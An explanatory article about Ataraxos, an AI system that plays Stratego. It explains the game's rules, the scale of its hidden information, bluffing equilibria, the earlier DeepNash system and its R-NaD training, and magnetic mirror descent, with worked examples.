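# Ataraxos, the AI system that beat the best human players at Stratego

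## What is Stratego, and why is it hard for a computer?

Ataraxos is an AI system that plays Stratego, a two-player board game in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University and Stanford built it and described it in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. By then, programs had been beating the best humans at chess, Go and two-player poker for years. Stratego took longer, partly because its games are long and can unfold in an enormous number of ways, but mainly because each player has to act on guesses about the other's pieces while revealing as little as possible about their own.

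The present form of Stratego dates from the Netherlands in the 1940s. It closely follows L'Attaque, a French game for which Hermance Edan filed a patent in 1908.

### The rules

The board has ten rows of ten squares. Two lakes, each two squares by two, lie in the middle, and no piece may enter or cross them. Under the rules of *Stratego Original*, published by Jumbo, each player has 40 pieces.

| Piece | Rank | Number | Special rule |
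|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 10 | 1 | Loses to the Spy if the Spy attacks first |
| General | 9 | 1 | |
| Colonel | 8 | 2 | |
| Major | 7 | 3 | |
| Captain | 6 | 4 | |
| Lieutenant | 5 | 4 | |
| Sergeant | 4 | 4 | |
| Miner | 3 | 5 | Removes Bombs |
| Scout | 2 | 8 | Moves any distance in a straight line |
| Spy | 1 | 1 | Beats the Marshal, but only when attacking |
| Bomb | none | 6 | Cannot move; destroys any attacker except a Miner |
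| Flag | none | 1 | Cannot move; its capture ends the game |

Before play starts, the players put a screen across the board, and each fills the four nearest rows with their own 40 pieces in any order, with the markings facing their owner. When they remove the screen, each player can see where the enemy pieces are but not which is which.

Red moves first, and the players then alternate. On each turn a player either moves one piece a single square forwards, backwards or sideways, or attacks an enemy piece on a neighbouring square. (A Scout can move several squares and attack in the same turn, though moving more than one square reveals that it is a Scout.) In an attack, both players declare their piece's rank. The lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. A winning attacker moves into the defender's square. Even a successful capture has a drawback, because it reveals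 the attacker's rank. After a General takes a Captain, the opponent knows which piece is the General and can keep weaker pieces away from it or send the Marshal after it.

A player wins by capturing the Flag, or when the opponent can no longer move. Draws occasionally happen, for instance when Bombs shield both Flags and neither side has a Miner left. To stop players from stalling, Jumbo forbids moving a piece back and forth between the same two squares more than three times. Tournaments also forbid a player who keeps chasing an enemy piece from making threats that bring back an earlier position, a rule explained in *The more squares rule* from the online games site Gravon.

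### How much is hidden

Everything a Stratego player doesn't know comes from the opponent's secret setup. If all forty pieces were different, they could be arranged on their forty squares in 40! ways (40 × 39 × 38 and so on down to 1), or about 8.2 × 10⁴⁷. But swapping two Scouts changes nothing, so this figure counts each setup many times. The number of distinct setups is 40! divided in turn by the number of ways to rearrange each group of identical pieces: 8! for the Scouts, 6! for the Bombs, 5! for the Miners, 4! each for the Captains, Lieutenants and Sergeants, 3! for the Majors and 2! for the Colonels.

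40! ÷ (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

The two players choose their setups independently, so the number of possible starting positions is the square of the figure for one player, about 2 × 10⁶⁶.

A Stratego player can deploy their pieces in about 10³³ ways, which gives about 10⁶⁶ combinations for both players. Writers on the game usually quote the larger number, but sometimes apply it to one player. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the earlier Stratego system DeepNash, gives 10⁶⁶ as the number of deployments "for each player" and compares it with the roughly 10³ two-card hands of Texas hold'em poker. The poker figure covers only one player, who receives one of 52 × 51 ÷ 2 = 1,326 possible hands. Two players' hands can be dealt in about 1.6 million ways. The matching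 comparison is therefore 10³³ against 10³ for one player, or 10⁶⁶ against 10⁶ for both. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) correctly gives the two-player ratio as 10⁶⁰.

Most of the roughly 10³³ possible setups are terrible. Good players don't put the Flag in the open on the front row, for example, so the number of plausible setups is much smaller. It is still far too large to list, and it shrinks slowly during play. Finding the enemy Marshal divides the number of possible setups by 40, but exposing one of the eight Scouts divides it by only 5. When an unknown piece first moves, the opponent learns that it isn't a Bomb or the Flag, which rules out just 17.5% of the setups.

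A *game tree* is a branching diagram of every way a game could go. Perolat and colleagues put Stratego's at about 10⁵³⁵ states, against 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit hold'em. (There are far fewer distinct legal positions, about 10¹¹⁵, because many sequences of moves lead to the same one.) The tree is so large partly because games are long. Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* gives the average game length as more than 380 moves, compared with around 40 in chess. Chess players count a turn by each side as one move, however, so the true ratio is nearer five to one.

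The size of Stratego's game tree doesn't fully explain why the game is hard for computers. No computer could list Go's game tree either, yet a program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Stratego's theoretical complexity doesn't set it apart either. *The computational complexity of Stratego perfect strategy*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, proves that Stratego with every piece face up, extended to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can solve every position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. But chess, extended in the same way, is also EXPTIME-complete, and chess programs play superbly without solving the game. They rely on a property that Stratego lacks, which a small example makes easier to see.

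### A small bluffing game

A game has *imperfect information* when some players know things that others do not. Stratego and poker have imperfect information, while chess and Go have perfect information because both players see everything. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each possible move in each situation. The probabilities are needed because a player in a game with hidden pieces cannot simply pick the best move, as a chess player can.

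Suppose that Blue has an unknown piece near Red's Colonel, which an earlier battle has exposed. As far as Red can tell, the piece is equally likely to be Blue's Marshal or a mere Scout. Blue can hold back, which scores nothing for either side, or advance and threaten the Colonel. If Blue advances, Red has two choices. Red can retreat, which gives up ground worth 1 point to Blue, or attack the unknown piece. Attacking the Marshal costs Red the Colonel, and Blue gains 3 points. Attacking the Scout lets Red break into Blue's position, and Blue loses 3 points. Whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes this a *zero-sum* game, as Stratego itself is. (The scores are invented, but the bluff is real: in a match that Perolat and colleagues describe, DeepNash chased a human player's Colonel with a Scout.)

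Blue should always advance with the Marshal, since Blue gains something whichever way the opponent replies. The harder decision is how often to advance with the Scout. Blue's average score across both possible pieces is as follows.

| How often Blue advances with the Scout | Red always retreats | Red always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.00 |

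Blue can guarantee an average of 0.75, whatever Red does, only by bluffing half the time at random. Red can take advantage of any fixed choice after working out what it is. If Blue never bluffs, Red can always retreat and hold Blue to an average of 0.50, and if Blue always bluffs, Red can always attack and hold Blue to an average of 0.

Red has to randomise too, attacking one time in four. Blue's Scout then gains 1 point three times out of four and loses 3 points the fourth time, which averages zero, so Blue gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. These two policies, Blue's bluffing at one half and Red's attacking at one quarter, form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a policy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*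 (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) states the guarantee for Stratego as a win rate of at least 50%, even against a perfect opponent.

The equilibrium policy earns less than it could against weak opponents. Against a timid Red who always retreats, Blue could earn 1.00 by bluffing every time, but the equilibrium policy earns only 0.75. However, a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness creates a weakness of their own. Game theorists measure such weakness by *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed policy. If Red always attacks, Blue's best reply earns 1.50, whereas a Red playing the equilibrium would hold Blue to 0.75, so Red's policy has an exploitability of 0.75 points. Exploitability is easy to calculate in a game this small, but Perolat and colleagues note that in full Stratego, finding the best possible opponent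 takes too much computation to be feasible.

The example also shows why a move has no fixed value. Suppose Blue advances with the Marshal. If Blue never bluffs, Red retreats and the advance earns 1 point. If Blue bluffs half the time and Red replies with the equilibrium policy, it earns 1.5 points on average. If Blue always bluffs, Red attacks and it earns 3. The board, the piece and the move are the same in all three cases, and the only difference is what Blue would have done with a Scout instead of the Marshal.

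### Why the methods of chess do not carry over

A chess program looks ahead. It tries out its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on for some number of moves, then estimates how good each resulting position is and works backwards to find the move that leads to the best one. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) that this works because each position has a single value in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see everything. That value is the result of best play by both sides from there on. It doesn't depend on how the position arose, apart from a few details such as whether a king may still castle, so a chess program can find a good move from a diagram in a newspaper.

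To judge a Stratego position, a player needs to know where the pieces are, and also which enemy pieces have moved, which ran away and from what, and which walked confidently up to a known Major. This history is evidence about the hidden ranks, but its strength depends on the opponent's policy. A confident advance means little from someone who bluffs constantly. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program, points out that this kind of reasoning is recursive in poker. What the opponent's actions reveal depends on what the opponent believes about the player's hand, which depends on what the player's own actions have revealed.

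A program that ignores this and looks ahead anyway can go wrong. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double, from one point to two, whenever either player chooses scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does so, all three choices average zero points. A program that looks one move ahead using those equilibrium values therefore rates all three moves equally. The values are correct, but they don't tell the program how often to choose each move. It might play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed could beat it by switching to paper. Brown and colleagues explain that the value of an action can depend on the probability of choosing it.

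A second test case shows that the right move can depend on parts of the game that never happen. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a game in which the first player sees the result of a coin toss and the second does not. The first player may sell the coin, for an average gain of 50 cents if it shows heads and an average loss of 50 cents if it shows tails. Otherwise the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The second player does best to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. If the second player guessed heads more often, the first player could take advantage by selling the coin when it shows heads and keeping it when it shows tails.

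Swapping the two sale prices also swaps the best guesses, to 75% heads and 25% tails. But the second player guesses only when no sale has taken place, so the prices don't affect any payoff still to come. A program that analyzed the guessing stage by itself, as a chess program analyzes the current position, could not find either answer.

Poker researchers found ways around the problem. One is to expand the definition of a position to include, for each player, the probability of every hand that player might hold. Brown and colleagues show that these expanded positions have single values again, which makes looking ahead valid. The approach is manageable in hold'em because there are few possible hands. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) counts 3.162 × 10¹⁷ game states in the simpler, fixed-bet version of two-player hold'em, but only 3.194 × 10¹⁴ *information sets*. An information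 set is a decision point as the player sees it, grouping together all the states that the player cannot tell apart. There are about 990 states per information set, and an opponent could hold exactly 990 different hands once a player has seen two cards of their own and five on the table.

The same list at the start of a Stratego game would have 1.4 × 10³³ entries. No computer can store that list or update it after each move, so a program that looks ahead in Stratego has to use a sample of the possible arrangements. Poker is also played in short hands, and a program can treat the rest of a hand as a problem of manageable size. Perolat and colleagues argue that Stratego can't be divided up so easily. Before DeepNash, no program played the full game better than a human amateur, and Schoenmakers (2021), in a thesis on Stratego programs, reports poor results for those built on minimax, the classic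 look-ahead method of chess.

### Learning from play

A program can also learn good moves instead of calculating them. A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It can take in a description of the board and output a probability for each legal move, which makes it a policy in the sense above. The numbers start out random, so the program plays randomly at first. In *reinforcement learning*, the program improves by trial and error. It receives a reward for winning and adjusts its numbers to make the moves that led to wins more likely. In *self-play*, the program learns by playing against itself, so it needs no human games to copy and its opponent is always as strong as it is. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, combined self-play with looking ahead to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

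In Stratego the reward comes only after hundreds of moves, so it is hard to tell which moves led to it. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden. In the bluffing game, suppose Blue never bluffs at first. Red learns to retreat every time. Blue then learns that bluffing always works, Red learns to attack every time, Blue stops bluffing, and the cycle starts again. Each change is the best reply to the current opponent, but neither player settles on the right mixture of choices. Perolat and colleagues designed DeepNash's training method to stop this cycling, and with it the program reached the level of human experts in 2022 without looking ahead.

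## How good was DeepNash, the system that came before?

DeepNash was the first program to play full Stratego at the level of human experts. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a preprint in June 2022 and published the work in *Science* that December. DeepNash beat earlier programs almost every time and won 42 of 50 rated games against people, which put it third in the rankings on Gravon. DeepMind announced that Stratego had been "mastered". Whether the results support that claim depends largely on who DeepNash's human opponents were.

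### Earlier programs

Students did much of the early published work on Stratego programs. *Monte Carlo Stratego* (Mets, 2008), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden, belongs to a line of work on programs that play out many random continuations and prefer the moves that score best on average. A bachelor's thesis from Utrecht, *Feasibility of Applying a Genetic Algorithm to Playing Stratego*, instead used an algorithm that varies a player's settings, keeps the versions that play best and varies those again. The resulting player could match other programs, but the thesis ends with suggestions for making it a challenge for people. In 2021 Schoenmakers turned from minimax to Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates the random playouts on the moves that look best so far.

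Programs also had their own tournament, the Computer Stratego World Championship. Several of its winners later served as opponents for DeepNash.

### Regularised Nash Dynamics

In the bluffing game, self-play went round in circles. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same thing happens in much larger games when the learning rule favours whichever moves have earned the most so far, while keeping some randomness. If the equilibrium uses every available move at least occasionally, the policies don't settle on it but keep coming back close to where they started. Their average over training does approach an equilibrium, but averaging neural networks is difficult, so this is little help to a program like DeepNash.

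The trouble is that nothing holds a policy at the equilibrium. When Red attacks one time in four, Blue's Scout earns the same on average whether it advances or holds back, so Blue has no reason to bluff exactly half the time. DeepNash's training method, *Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), supplies a reason by changing the rewards. It is a form of *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference policy during training. The method works as follows:

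1. Start with a reference policy, such as one that gives every move the same probability.
2. Change the rewards to penalise each player for moving away from the reference.
3. Train by self-play with the changed rewards until the policies settle.
4. Make the result the new reference, and return to step 2.

If a player chooses move *a* and the opponent chooses move *b*, the player's changed reward is:

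r(a, b) − η log[π(a) ÷ μ(a)] + η log[π′(b) ÷ μ′(b)]

Here r(a, b) is the ordinary reward, π(a) is the probability of move *a* under the player's current policy, and μ(a) is its probability under the reference policy. The symbols π′ and μ′ stand for the opponent's current and reference policies, and η (eta) sets the size of the penalty. If the reference policy makes a move 10% of the time and the current policy makes it 40% of the time, the player loses η × log 4, or about 1.39η, each time they make that move. The player gets a bonus for making a move that is now rarer than in the reference, but on average the penalties outweigh the bonuses unless the two policies are identical. The last term in the formula gives one player whatever the other loses, which keeps the game zero-sum. In turn-based games like Stratego, only the player who is moving is penalized.

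The bluffing game shows why the reference has to change. Suppose η is 0.5, both players start from a reference of 50%, and Blue always advances with the Marshal. Solving the changed game again and again, with a new reference each time, gives these policies:

| Round | Blue bluffs with the Scout | Red attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 32% |
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 48% | 22% |
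| 4 | 52% | 23% |
| 5 | 52% | 25% |
| 6 | 51% | 26% |
| 7 | 50% | 25% |

The first round settles away from the true equilibrium because the penalty keeps Red too close to the 50% reference, and Blue bluffs less in response. If training stopped there, Red would attack too often. As the reference moves, the penalty distorts the game less, and the policies approach the true equilibrium of 50% and 25%. A larger η makes each round settle faster but puts its solution further from the original game's equilibrium.

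In their experiments, Perolat and colleagues phased in each new reference gradually over the first half of a round, so that the rewards didn't jump. The method worked in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with 936 information sets, even when the penalty was large. Liar's Dice, the biggest of their four test games, had 24,576, which is still far fewer than Stratego has.

Their proof that the rounds lead to an exact equilibrium applies only to games in which every equilibrium uses all the available moves at least occasionally. Stratego almost certainly fails this condition, since some moves, such as losing the Marshal by attacking a known Bomb, are usually bad. The researchers conjectured that the result holds more widely, but could not prove it. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on a newer learning method, states more broadly that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. But a proof about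 exact solutions can't guarantee that a neural network, which only approximates them, will reach an equilibrium in a game as large as Stratego.

### The network, and why it did not look ahead

DeepNash's policy is a neural network. According to the *Science* paper, its input is a stack of board-shaped grids that record DeepNash's own pieces, what each side has revealed about its pieces, and the last 40 moves. One of the network's four outputs estimates how well the game is going. The other three give probabilities for where to place pieces in the setup, which piece to move, and where to move it.

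The team also made the finished program discard very unlikely moves. Training leaves a small probability on many bad moves, and the risk adds up over a long game of Stratego. A player with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious blunder on each turn would have nearly a one-in-five chance of making at least one over 200 turns.

Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who later joined the DeepNash team, said in Delta's *Stratego, the art of war* (2007) that chess players have to look as far forward as they can, whereas the challenge in Stratego is "thinking backwards". He meant remembering the game so far and drawing conclusions from it. He added that a player who loses a piece learns the rank of the piece that took it, and that forgetting this makes the loss a complete waste. DeepNash had an advantage here because its input always included every rank the opponent had revealed.

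DeepNash chose each move directly from the network's probabilities, so all of the hard computation took place during training. Perolat and colleagues gave two main reasons for not looking ahead. The game tree was too large for the kind of search AlphaZero used, and early in a game, when DeepNash knew little about the enemy pieces, trying to identify them would be "ineffective, if not impossible".

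Playing without search avoided the problems of searching with hidden information, but it meant that DeepNash could not check during a game whether the opponent had a strong reply to a move, as a chess program can. It depended instead on its network having learned good responses to positions that it had usually never encountered.

### The tests

In its first test, DeepNash played other programs, such as Probe, Asmodeus and Master of the Flag. Its lowest win rate against any of them was 97.1%, over 800 games, and it often won every game. This made it clearly the best Stratego program of its time. These results are much weaker evidence of how DeepNash compared with expert players, because the earlier programs had barely reached amateur level.

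A program that aims for an equilibrium doesn't look for its opponent's weaknesses, but it can still win by such lopsided scores in Stratego because it is easy to make mistakes that lose against almost anyone, such as leaving the Flag exposed. Rock-paper-scissors is different, because no choice is a mistake against a random player. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested an R-NaD player that was hard to exploit but did not exploit the other players, and its overall score was not far from that of a player choosing at random.

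In the second test, DeepNash played 50 rated games against people on Gravon over two weeks in April 2022 and won 42 of them, or 84%. The discussion under sanxiyn's *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives DeepNash's rating as 1799, which placed it third in Gravon's 2022 ranking. It also reached the top three of the site's all-time ranking, which is more impressive because the 2022 ranking covered only the first few months of the year and could be missing strong players who had not been active since January.

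If each of the fifty games were an independent trial against a typical opponent from the same group, the 95% confidence interval for DeepNash's win rate would run from about 71% to 92%. Even the bottom of that range is well above half, so luck can't explain the result. But fifty games are too few to place DeepNash precisely among the leading players, especially without its results against each one.

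### Was Stratego "mastered"?

Gizmodo quotes the DeepMind researchers as saying that DeepNash was, to their knowledge, the first AI to learn to play Stratego "at a human expert level". The Gravon results support that claim well. Perolat and colleagues made a stronger claim in the announcement, writing that the game "has now been mastered", which suggests that DeepNash had at least matched the best players in the world.

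The announcement describes the opponents as top expert players on Gravon but does not name them or state whether they included current or former world champions. Videos of four of the games also keep them anonymous. DeepNash played rated games against various players on a public site, rather than matches in which two players meet repeatedly and have time to study each other. A high rating normally requires wins against other highly rated players, so the opposition was probably strong. But two people were still rated above DeepNash, which placed third.

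De Boer played against DeepNash, and the announcement quotes him as surprised by its level. He had never heard of a program coming close to beating an experienced player in a match. He also expected that DeepNash "would do very well" at the human World Championships if it could take part. His opinion was well informed, but he was one of the paper's authors, and DeepMind did not test the prediction. Ataraxos later played a match against a champion, Pim Niemeijer.

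The human standard may also be lower in Stratego than in chess. Thousands of people have studied chess full time, with help from strong programs, and Stratego has no comparable group. When de Boer won his third world title in 2007, he finished ahead of 44 other players, and he told Delta that nobody could make a living from the game. A commenter under sanxiyn's post was confident that top Stratego players, unlike those in chess, were nowhere near the best level a person could reach. The commenter gave no evidence, but the small amateur field makes the claim plausible. A program could therefore reach the top of the Gravon rankings and still have a lot of room to improve.

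In a stricter sense, "mastered" would mean that DeepNash had found a policy close to equilibrium, which no opponent could beat on average. The announcement says that its style of play "converges to a Nash equilibrium". Nobody could check this, because calculating exploitability is infeasible for full Stratego. Winning 84% of games against people doesn't prove it either, because a policy may have a serious weakness that none of its opponents found in 50 games.

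### How DeepNash played

The games do show that DeepNash had learned skills that people associate with good Stratego. It varied its setups so that opponents could not predict where particular pieces would be, and it chose at random between moves that seemed equally good.

DeepNash would also give up strong pieces for information. In one game against a human player, it lost a Major and a Colonel early on, while the opponent kept every piece ranked Major or higher. In return, DeepNash learned the positions of the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors. At the start of a game, finding those five pieces would divide the number of possible enemy setups by about 6.6 million. A player who knows where the strongest enemy pieces are can also keep valuable pieces away from them and attack elsewhere. DeepNash was well behind on a simple count of pieces, but its network estimated a 70%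 chance of winning, and it won.

In the game where DeepNash chased a Colonel with a Scout, the bluff worked because DeepNash had already lost its General, so its only remaining piece that could beat a Colonel was the Marshal. The human player concluded that the chasing piece was probably the Marshal and tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy. But even a Scout outranks the Spy, so DeepNash captured the Spy while risking only one of its least valuable pieces. Its real Marshal was much safer after that.

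Nobody programmed this tactic. Bluffing is part of the equilibrium even in the tiny game with one Scout and one Colonel, so a training method that approaches equilibrium ought to produce it. A few chosen games illustrate DeepNash's style, but they don't show how often its bluffs worked or how often it gave up a Colonel for too little in return.

### Was the special training method necessary?

DeepNash's results showed that R-NaD could work in a very large game, but they left open whether a simpler method would also have worked. The obvious alternative was an ordinary *policy-gradient method*, which adjusts a network directly to make well-rewarded moves more likely. Researchers had largely dismissed these methods for games with hidden information because of the cycling problem.

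In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier experiments had used poor settings. Common policy-gradient methods already reward a policy for keeping some randomness and limit how far it can change in one update. With a stronger reward for randomness than usual, these features might have much the same effect as R-NaD's changing rewards.

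The researchers compared seven algorithms on five games small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four were forms of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They tried 50 groups of settings for each algorithm in each game, then ran the best five again from new random starting points, for a total of 7,000 training runs. Three policy-gradient methods did best, performing about equally well. R-NaD matched or came close to them in some cases, but was usually easier to exploit.

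These games are much shorter than Stratego, and four of the five are closely related, so the ranking could differ in a game lasting hundreds of moves. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that R-NaD might have done better with settings they didn't try. They stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all seven algorithms were still improving at that point.

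## How does Ataraxos learn by playing against itself?

Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing against itself, much as DeepNash did. It differed in how much it changed its play after each game, according to an Ars Technica report that Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes. The researchers made large changes early in training and small ones later, because hidden information tends to make self-play cycle through the same strategies.

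The news reports don't include a formula for these changes. But Samuel Sokota, the Ataraxos paper's lead author, had earlier studied a learning rule for the same problem, and the rule is simple enough to work through by hand for rock-paper-scissors.

### The two networks

Two neural networks learned at the same time through self-play, one for setting up the pieces and one for moving them, according to *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, an attendee's informal notes on a guest lecture Sokota gave in November 2025.

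The setup network is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It fills the board one square at a time, much as a language model writes text one word at a time. It therefore makes 40 choices in a row, each between at most 12 kinds of piece, instead of choosing from a list of 1.4 × 10³³ setups. Its only feedback is whether the setup went on to win or lose. This is a weak signal because a setup with a badly placed Flag can still win if the opponent blunders, so it takes many games to distinguish good setups from bad ones.

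The move network scores every pair of squares, presumably the square a piece leaves and the square it enters, and converts the scores into probabilities. It also estimates the chance of winning, which helps with judging moves long before the game ends. If the estimate falls from 60% before a move to 50% shortly afterwards, the move counts as somewhat poor, even if the program goes on to win. Training combines these estimates with the final result. Without them, every move would be judged only by whether the game was won or lost, and a game can last up to 2,000 moves, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

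### Why self-play goes round in circles

This kind of feedback measures how well a move does against the current opponent. In self-play the opponent is learning too, so how well a given move does keeps changing. "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it," says one of the researchers in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

Rock-paper-scissors is one of the simplest games with hidden information, because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. At equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time.

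Suppose a program starts out playing rock too often, choosing it 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and plays against a copy of itself. Paper beats the copy's rock 60% of the time and loses to its scissors 20% of the time, so paper scores 0.4 on average. Rock scores 0, and scissors scores −0.4. If both copies kept switching entirely to the best reply, they would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever.

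Learning programs usually change more gradually. One common rule multiplies the probability of each option by e^(η × score), where e is about 2.718, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The *step size*, η, sets how large the change is. (In DeepNash's formula, η was the size of the penalty.) With η = 1, paper rises from 20% to 29.8%, rock stays at 60% and scissors drops from 20% to 13.4%. After rescaling, the new policy is 58% rock, 29% paper and 13% scissors. Both copies make the same change, so one row of the table describes both.

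| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 8% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 9% | 74% | 17% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 3% | 26% | 71% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 86% | 0.80 |
| 13 | 61% | 1% | 38% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.90 |

After 16 updates the program favours rock again, but now it plays rock 93% of the time. With each change of favourite, it has played the new favourite more often, going from 60% to 74%, 86% and 93%. The updates have made the program much worse, since the best possible opponent could now win 0.90 points per game instead of 0.40.

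The swings grow because the program reacts late. By update 8, rock is the best reply to the frequent scissors, but its probability has fallen to 3%, and even a high-scoring option needs several updates to recover from that low. Meanwhile, the probability of scissors climbs to 86%.

The average of the first 16 policies in this run, including the starting one, is 33.7% rock, 28.6% paper and 37.7% scissors. Its exploitability is 0.09, far lower than that of any single policy in the run. But because neural networks are hard to average, the final policy has to be good by itself.

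Smaller steps slow the circling but don't bring the policy closer to equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a policy that starts near the equilibrium takes about 109 updates to go round once and ends up about 20% farther away than it began. In rock-paper-scissors, every update of this kind moves an unbalanced policy slightly farther from equilibrium, however small the step. Shrinking the steps over time therefore can't be the whole remedy, because nothing would pull the policy towards equilibrium.

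Self-play can go worse in other games. Rudolph and colleagues, citing Cheung and Piliouras, note that simple policy-gradient methods generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic in self-play.

### Magnetic mirror descent

The missing pull comes from a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, studied a learning rule called *magnetic mirror descent*. At each update, the program switches to the policy π that maximises:

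Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the policy's expected score, where π(a) is the probability of option *a* and q(a) is the average score of *a* against the current opponent. The second term penalizes differing from a reference policy ρ, which the researchers call the magnet, and α sets the strength of this penalty. The third penalizes differing from the current policy π_t. When η is large, this third penalty is small, so the policy can change a lot in one update.

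KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two policies differ:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) ÷ ρ(a)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It is about 0.15 between a policy that plays 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors and one that plays each a third of the time. DeepNash's changed rewards contained the same logarithm, so on average they penalised a player in the same way for moving away from the reference policy.

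No searching is needed to find the best π. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the total, which means that the following quantity has to be equal for all options:

q(a) − α log[π(a) ÷ ρ(a)] − (1/η) log[π(a) ÷ π_t(a)]

Solving for π(a) gives the new policy, up to the usual rescaling to 100%:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(η q(a))]^(1 ÷ (1 + αη))

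If α is zero, the reference policy has no effect and this becomes the plain rule that kept cycling. If α and η are both 1 and the reference gives every option the same probability, the rule multiplies each current probability by e^score as before, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. From the same lopsided start, the first update gives √0.600 = 0.775 for rock, √0.298 = 0.546 for paper and √0.134 = 0.366 for scissors. Dividing by their total gives 46%, 32% and 22%.

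| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 33% | 33% | 34% | under 0.01 |

The policy still overshoots a little, with paper the most likely move after three updates and scissors after eight, but each swing is smaller than the last. The plain rule adds up all past scores with equal weight, including scores against opponents that have since changed how they play. The square root halves the weight of every old score at each update, so the policy mostly reflects recent opponents.

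### Why the changes should start large and end small

In rock-paper-scissors, the reference policy happens to be the equilibrium, which makes magnetic mirror descent look better than it usually is. In most games the two differ, and the method settles where each player's policy best balances scoring well against staying near the reference. When the reference gives all options the same probability, this result is called a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favour better options but still choose worse ones some of the time.

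The version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes is a fairer test. Its Nash equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, so a reference of one third each pulls the policy away from the right answer. A smaller α weakens the pull, but the program then has to learn more slowly. Sokota and colleagues prove that the method converges if

η ≤ α ÷ L²

where L measures how strongly one player's scores can react to a change in the other's policy. In a game with a single move each, L can be set to the largest payoff, which is 1 in the ordinary game and 2 in the doubled one. Under this condition, the KL divergence between the compromise and the current policies shrinks at every update to at most 1 ÷ (1 + αη) of what it was. (In the ordinary game above, with α and η both 1, the theorem promises that it will at least halve. It actually shrank by about two thirds each time.)

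For the doubled game, the compromise and the guaranteed speed at three values of α are as follows.

| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Largest η allowed | Updates guaranteed to halve the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 30.6% | 26.7% | 0.23 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 43.9% | 33.4% | 22.7% | 0.12 | 0.125 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 0.02 | 0.025 | 278 |

With α at 1, the program gets close to its target in a few updates, but the target is a mediocre policy. Lowering α to 0.1 makes the target nearly perfect, but the program may need hundreds of updates to make the same progress. It therefore makes sense to start with a strong pull and large steps, which bring the policy into roughly the right area, and then reduce both. The reported training of Ataraxos follows this pattern, with large changes early and smaller ones later.

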